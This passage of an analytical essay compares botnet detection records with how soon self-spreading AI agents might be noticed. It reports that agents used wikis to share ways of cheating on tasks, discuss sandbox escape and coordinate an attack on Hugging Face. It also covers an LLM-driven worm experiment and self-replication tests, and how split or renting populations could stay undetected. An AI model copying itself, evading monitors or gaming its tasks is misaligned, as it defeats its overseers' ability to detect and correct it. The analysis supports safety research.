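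They found 302,953 malware domains that had been active at least two weeks before anyone analysed the malware sample that used them, and many had been active for months. Domains used by unwanted programs such as adware had been active for 192 days on average. This category may matter for proxy botnets, since antivirus companies seem to have put 911's software in it. Public blocklists were often even slower, and added a fifth of their domains more than 500 days after the researchers' systems had run the malware.

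These gaps show that useful traces often exist long before a sample reaches an analyst, but not how many machines were infected at the time. They also do not show that hundreds of thousands of botnets went unnoticed, because many of the domains belonged to malware that analysts had known for years, including about 5,000 linked to Sality and 41,000 to Virut. Some lookups may date from a domain's previous owner, a problem that also affects the early trace of one group of Mirai servers. Lever and colleagues checked when domains had expired and still found long gaps, but criminals may also register domains early and leave them unused for a while so that they look trustworthy.

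Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, came closer to measuring size. They studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. Symantec had records of the programs that users had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008, including programs that no one considered malicious at the time. The researchers searched these records for the first appearance of files that Symantec had later linked to known flaws.

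"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws that attackers seemed to have exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not been known as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the files used in the attacks had appeared on no more than 102 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000, as other criminals began to use the same flaws.

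The figure for Conficker, one of the large exceptions, is not good evidence of how large it grew unnoticed. Bilge and Dumitras report that the worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection, using a flaw that was still secret. But other records show its scans beginning on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft published the fix. Bilge and Dumitras linked files to the flaw through antivirus labels, and the labels for this flaw covered five families of malware. Some of those programs may have been spreading by other means before their authors added the exploit.

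The study also provides two real lists for a Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Its automated search found 18 zero-day flaws, seven of which were among the 31 that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. The estimated total is 18 × 31 / 7, or about 80, against 42 on the two lists combined. However, the yearly figures in the paper add up to 43 reported flaws, not 31, which would raise the estimate to about 110. The automated search also could not find attacks through web pages and missed malware that changed its code with each copy. It therefore covered a partly different set of attacks from the analysts, which reduces the overlap and makes either estimate too high. Attacks too rare for either method to find would make the estimates too low.

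### What may be running unnoticed today

Both searches of old records had to start from something analysts had since identified, either a malware sample or a known flaw. They could not find attacks that remain unknown, so the missed attacks they found are only part of the total.

Small unknown botnets almost certainly exist. In the example above, 93 percent of botnets with 200 bots were still unknown after a year, and most of Bilge and Dumitras's zero-day attacks reached fewer computers than that. A large unknown botnet would have to be much quieter. One with 100,000 bots accumulates 36.5 million bot-days in a year. Its chance of staying unrecognised for that year depends on λ:

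| Discovery rate per bot per day | Chance that 100,000 bots go unrecognised for a year |
|---|---|
| One in a million | Practically none |
| One in ten million | 3 percent |
| One in 100 million | 69 percent |

If the rate for Mirai and AVrecon, one discovery per few million bot-days, were typical, a botnet of this size would very rarely go undiscovered for a year. But some proxy botnets have probably had lower discovery rates. Popa had existed for about three years when XLab listed some of its domains in 2025. Even if it averaged only 100,000 devices, it had accumulated about 110 million bot-days by then. Some company may have recognised it earlier without publishing, in which case it accumulated fewer bot-days before discovery.

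A botnet of several hundred thousand consumer devices could therefore plausibly be running today without any public description. The known cases can't show how many such botnets there are. Comparing lists from observers who use different methods would help estimate the number, especially if the lists included botnets that companies track privately and the dates the companies first noticed them. Hiesgen and colleagues did something similar for flood attacks. They gave companies a combined list of victims from academic records, and the companies reported which of these victims also appeared in their own data. The companies did not have to hand over their full records, which makes a similar comparison of botnets more realistic.

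## What the cases suggest about self-spreading AI

No confirmed case of an AI model spreading by itself from machine to machine outside a test appears to be public. Estimates of how large such a population could grow unnoticed therefore rest on comparisons, and botnets are the obvious one. The argument has four steps:

1. Botnets are automated populations that spread themselves across other people's machines.
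2. Observers noticed the known botnets at certain sizes.
3. A self-spreading population of AI agents would resemble a botnet in the ways that affect detection.
4. Observers would therefore notice the AI population at a similar size.

Only some botnets spread themselves. Conficker and Mirai did, but Emotet, 911 S5 and XCPE reached new machines by other routes.

The sizes vary too much to give a single figure, so "a similar size" in the second step could mean anything from hundreds of devices to millions. Conficker had at most about 115,000 machines when an analyst recognised it, while Lumen could follow the JDY cluster at 650. Some proxy botnets passed a million devices before the public learned how they worked. The cases also include only networks that somebody found.

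The third step depends on how AI agents behave, and until 2026 there was little evidence about that.

### METR's analysis and the replies

Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people working on AI safety were neglecting the danger of AI that copies itself and adapts, and that the world was approaching a point of no return. That year METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an analysis of the same danger, which it called "rogue replication". The analysis covered agents outside anyone's control that obtain money and chips and use them to run more copies of themselves.

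METR was concerned about populations of self-spreading AI running on more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and an H100-equivalent is any hardware with the same computing power. METR thought the authorities would struggle to shut down such a population if it ran on hidden clusters of chips. METR's authors disagreed about how much the threat mattered.

Critics replied that agents become more exposed as they do more. Agents that earn money, buy chips and resist removal have to deal with banks, sellers, victims and police, and a larger population deals with more of them. The counter-argument is that the agents could split into many separate groups, so that the rest would keep running if one were found.

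The discovery model from the previous section shows how much this could matter. If 10,000 machines form one network and the discovery rate is one in a million per machine per day, the chance that somebody recognises the network within a year is 97 percent. If they form 100 unconnected networks of 100 machines, each network's chance is less than 4 percent, and about 96 of them would still be unknown after a year. This assumes that finding one network does not help anyone find the others. However, copies of the same model are likely to behave alike, so an analyst who has found one network has some idea of what to look for.

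Another reply is that the most capable models need servers full of expensive chips. A rogue agent would have to pay for these without a large company's discounts, while competing with companies and criminals who may have better models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year, eight times the average yearly income that prosecutors attribute to the alleged operator of 911 S5. This reply is weaker if the agents steal their computing power or use small models.

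Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, compared replicating AI with internet worms, which were common until the 2010s. Rohlf attributed their decline to better detection, faster patching and organised sinkholing, among other things. Attackers also came to prefer stealth, and the flaws that worms exploit became more valuable for spying. These obstacles would affect an AI worm too. Rohlf's other main argument was that no existing model could find and exploit flaws well enough to spread, but tests in 2026 have made this out of date.

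### A worm that runs on a language model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it targets. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws can stop it. The researchers used an openly available language model from 2025 without training it further. The model fits on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

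The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and household-type devices. Five counted as having a suitable graphics card. On a machine without one, the worm's copy sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with no human guidance after the start.

| Average per run | Number |
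|---|---|
| Machines in the network | 33 |
| Weaknesses the worm correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines it took full control of | 23.1 |
| Machines it copied itself to | 20.4 |

The worm exploited 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70 percent of the network. The paper states 73.8 percent, but that figure is the share of the identified weaknesses. In some runs the worm reached seven generations, meaning copies up to seven steps from the original.

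The network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm had no features for hiding. The experiment therefore shows that a model of this size can sustain a worm, but it does not measure how soon a defender would notice it.

The AI worm's failures give a rough idea of the evidence it would leave. Over the 15 runs, it made 954 attempts and 306 copies, or about two failures per copy. A worm that scans at random for 300,000 vulnerable devices sends about 14,000 probes per new victim. But each of the AI worm's attempts could take dozens of steps against one machine, which gives that machine's defenders much more to notice than a single probe would. On a real network, the AI worm would also examine many machines it could not enter.

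The worm spread more slowly than earlier worms. It grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of 38 hours, compared with 56 minutes to 2.3 hours for Conficker's first night. Its growth was closer to linear than exponential, and it levelled off as the easy targets ran out. The worm might spread even more slowly in the real world, because all the copies in the experiment used a pool of graphics cards that the researchers provided. In a separate test with cards attached to the target machines, the worm set up a working model of its own in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

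A worm that doubled every 38 hours would give analysts days to react before it became much larger, but a faster model or a network with more graphics cards could shorten that time.

### Palisade's tests and Anthropic's warning

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether models could break into another computer and start a working copy of themselves there. The researchers placed the models in a controlled network and told them to find weaknesses and copy themselves, and some succeeded (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

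*AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks* (Basckeira, 2026) reports success rates of 81 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best rate a year earlier was 6 percent. A small version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also reached 33 percent on a single graphics card.

The 81 percent is not a rate of self-copying, because only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen instead, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This matters for detection because a rogue copy of Claude would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's servers, while anyone can download Qwen.

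Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who did not take part, compared the test environment to "soft jelly" and pointed out that the researchers had planted the weaknesses. O'Reilly thought even moderate monitoring in a real company could make the results look much less alarming.

A later warning connects this research with the TV box botnets. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, October 2026) reports that experiments by Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI, showed that cheap TV boxes can run capable models. The team thought worms built on small models might soon spread across poorly secured household devices. *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (Slashdot, 2026) mentions smart fridges and vacuum cleaners as possible targets. The warning is a forecast, and running a model on a TV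 box is much easier than getting that model to break into the next one.

### The agents on a German wiki

The best-known AI agents to act without permission in 2026 were OpenAI's own, running on computers the company had provided, and they did not copy themselves. During web research tasks, they began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, as a message board where they shared answers and ways to cheat on their tasks.

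Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report more than 15,000 edits by the agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
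| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 to 22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits |
| 22 June | The activity stops |
| 1 and 2 July | Agents make a last series of edits |
| Late August | Outside researchers recognise the authors as AI agents |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |

The moderator saw the posts within nine days but mistook them for ordinary spam, much as an analyst in 2016 could have mistaken Mirai's scans for those of an older botnet. Outsiders took about three months to recognize what the posts were. By then the agents had been inactive for almost two months, so the live population on the wiki was zero.

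OpenAI may have known much earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to the company. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody inside OpenAI recognised them after about four weeks. Seetharaman and Satter's sources say only that officials learned of the incident some weeks before September.

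The number of agents is uncertain. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports a cumulative total of 3,700 different names over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, so one agent could have used several, and several agents could have shared one. If each name belonged to one agent that ran for a full day, and names were spread over time in the same way as edits, about 460 agents were active at once in the busiest week. The tasks apparently had time limits, so the true number may be lower.

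Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues found the wiki agents by searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They did so after other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

That attack involved a larger group and was better documented. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined OpenAI's own transcripts. In July the company launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. One of them set up a message board on 8 July. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours and roughly 1,200 by 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, eight days after the number of messages peaked.

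This group grew quickly without making copies. The agents already existed and joined when they came across the board, so the group could not grow larger than the number of agents OpenAI had launched. Botnets have no close equivalent, because a bot does not decide whether to join. The incidents are weak evidence of how an AI worm would spread, but they show that hundreds of agents can work together for days before the company running them finds out.

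### What an AI population would leave to notice

An AI agent that carries its own model is much larger than most malware. Mirai's program was smaller than a megabyte. O'Reilly, quoted by Landymore, said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would create a lot of noise. At 20 megabits per second, a common upload speed for a home connection, each transfer would take about 11 hours.

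But several copies can share one model. In the Toronto network, only five machines were meant to run a model, so an average run would have needed at most five large transfers for about 20 copies. The other copies would have sent regular requests to those machines. Companies such as Lumen already look for similar traffic between botnets and their control servers. A model for a TV box would also have to be small, perhaps a gigabyte or two, which is about the size of the films these boxes regularly download.

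Machines that can run larger models are less common, and their owners have more reason to watch them. Renting out an eight-chip server at $2 per chip per hour would bring in $384 a day. An owner who loses that much will probably investigate sooner than someone whose TV box has become slightly slower. However, Guan and colleagues note that companies have shipped millions of graphics cards of the types they used, so there would be many targets.

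Agents that rent computing power need income, so like botnet operators, they risk being exposed by customers or victims. Rohlf suggests that they could do freelance work or commit crimes, and expects crime to attract police and security researchers. Agents that run entirely on stolen machines or on their developer's own servers could do without income.

If agents rent their chips, they would leave none of the traces that analysts used to recognise botnets, such as infected devices, probes reaching network telescopes and antivirus alerts. The evidence would be in the records of cloud companies and payment services. 911 S5 ran on rented servers for years, which suggests that renting by itself attracts little attention.

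Botnets are also easy to recognise when their bots behave alike, as Mirai's did. The Toronto worm wrote its attacks as it went along, so a defender who recorded one attack could not count on seeing the same one again. It sometimes changed its own code when an attempt failed, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and checked each machine independently. It could also use newly published information, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended.

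Agents that run on the same model share habits. After the wiki report came out, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that the search found more sites within hours. Volunteers soon listed at least 14 sites, though most had only a handful of posts and many remain unconfirmed.

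*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of these finds, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had made close to 30 edits there between May and July. Apparently nobody had recognised the edits as the work of these agents, but they were easy to find once researchers knew what to search for. This is evidence against the idea that separate groups would stay hidden after one was discovered. However, the agents had not tried to vary their language, and a population under pressure to hide might.

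Defenders had no AI agents in 2008 or 2016, and the effect of having them now is hard to measure. The researchers who found the wiki had used an AI model, Kimi K3, to suggest kinds of websites that agents could write to. AI can also miss things. Anthropic used an agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models might have gained internet access during security tests. The search led to three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing data for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

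### From machines to computing power

Even if botnets showed how many machines could be infected before anyone noticed, that number would be a poor measure of how much AI those machines could run. For example, the number of machines needed to match METR's 10,000 H100-equivalents depends almost entirely on their type.

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at a precision commonly used for AI. The older A100, which the Toronto group used, performs about 312 trillion. If a cheap TV box performs 0.1 trillion, it would take 10,000 boxes to match one H100 and 100 million to reach METR's scale.

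The result changes if memory speed is the limit, as it often is when a model writes text for a single user. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read much of the model from memory. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, an A100 about 2,000, and a TV box perhaps 10.

| Type of machine | Machines needed, by operations per second | Machines needed, by memory speed |
|---|---|---|
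| Server with eight H100s | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Computer with one A100 | 32,000 | 17,000 |
| Cheap TV box | 100 million | 3.4 million |

XCPE's 1.3 million boxes would equal 130 H100s by the first measure and about 3,900 by the second. Both figures are for boxes that are always on and do nothing else, so the real contribution would be smaller.

Neither measure accounts for each machine's memory. A model that fills an 80-gigabyte card would need the combined memory of at least 40 boxes with two gigabytes each, and home internet connections are too slow for the boxes to work together like one chip. The XCPE boxes could at best have run a very large number of small models. For tasks that need a capable model, a million boxes might be less useful than a single server.

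Counts of infected machines, models and agents could differ by factors of hundreds for the same population. One server can run many agents from a single copy of a model by processing their requests together, so OpenAI's 1,200 agents may have needed far fewer than 1,200 machines. Most copies of the Toronto worm had no model of their own and added reach but no computing power.

### How the comparison could mislead in either direction

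Botnet sizes may overestimate how far an AI population could spread before someone noticed. Many of the largest botnets consisted of devices whose owners were very unlikely to notice a problem, while the machines best suited to running AI are expensive and often have professional administrators. The Toronto worm also grew far more slowly than Conficker or Mirai, which gives observers more time to detect it at each size. Researchers have been looking for rogue agents since the summer of 2026, as some were looking for a worm in the weeks before Conficker appeared.

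The comparison could also make people too confident. By the table above, 1,250 well-equipped servers would reach METR's scale of concern. That is fewer machines than JDY had in 2026, and JDY's targets included closely watched military networks. A population of servers that attacked nobody and paid its bills would have no victims to start an investigation. An AI worm might also adapt to defenders faster than Conficker's author, who needed days to release a new version after the Working Group announced itself. An agent can try something else as soon as an attempt fails.

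How useful botnets are as a guide depends on where the agents run. For small models on TV boxes and routers, the devices, their owners and many of the observers would be the same as for Kimwolf or XCPE, so the known botnet sizes are at least relevant. For agents on rented chips or inside an AI company, the people most likely to notice work for the cloud provider or the company itself. The botnet cases provide almost no evidence about how quickly those people would notice or whether they would tell anyone.
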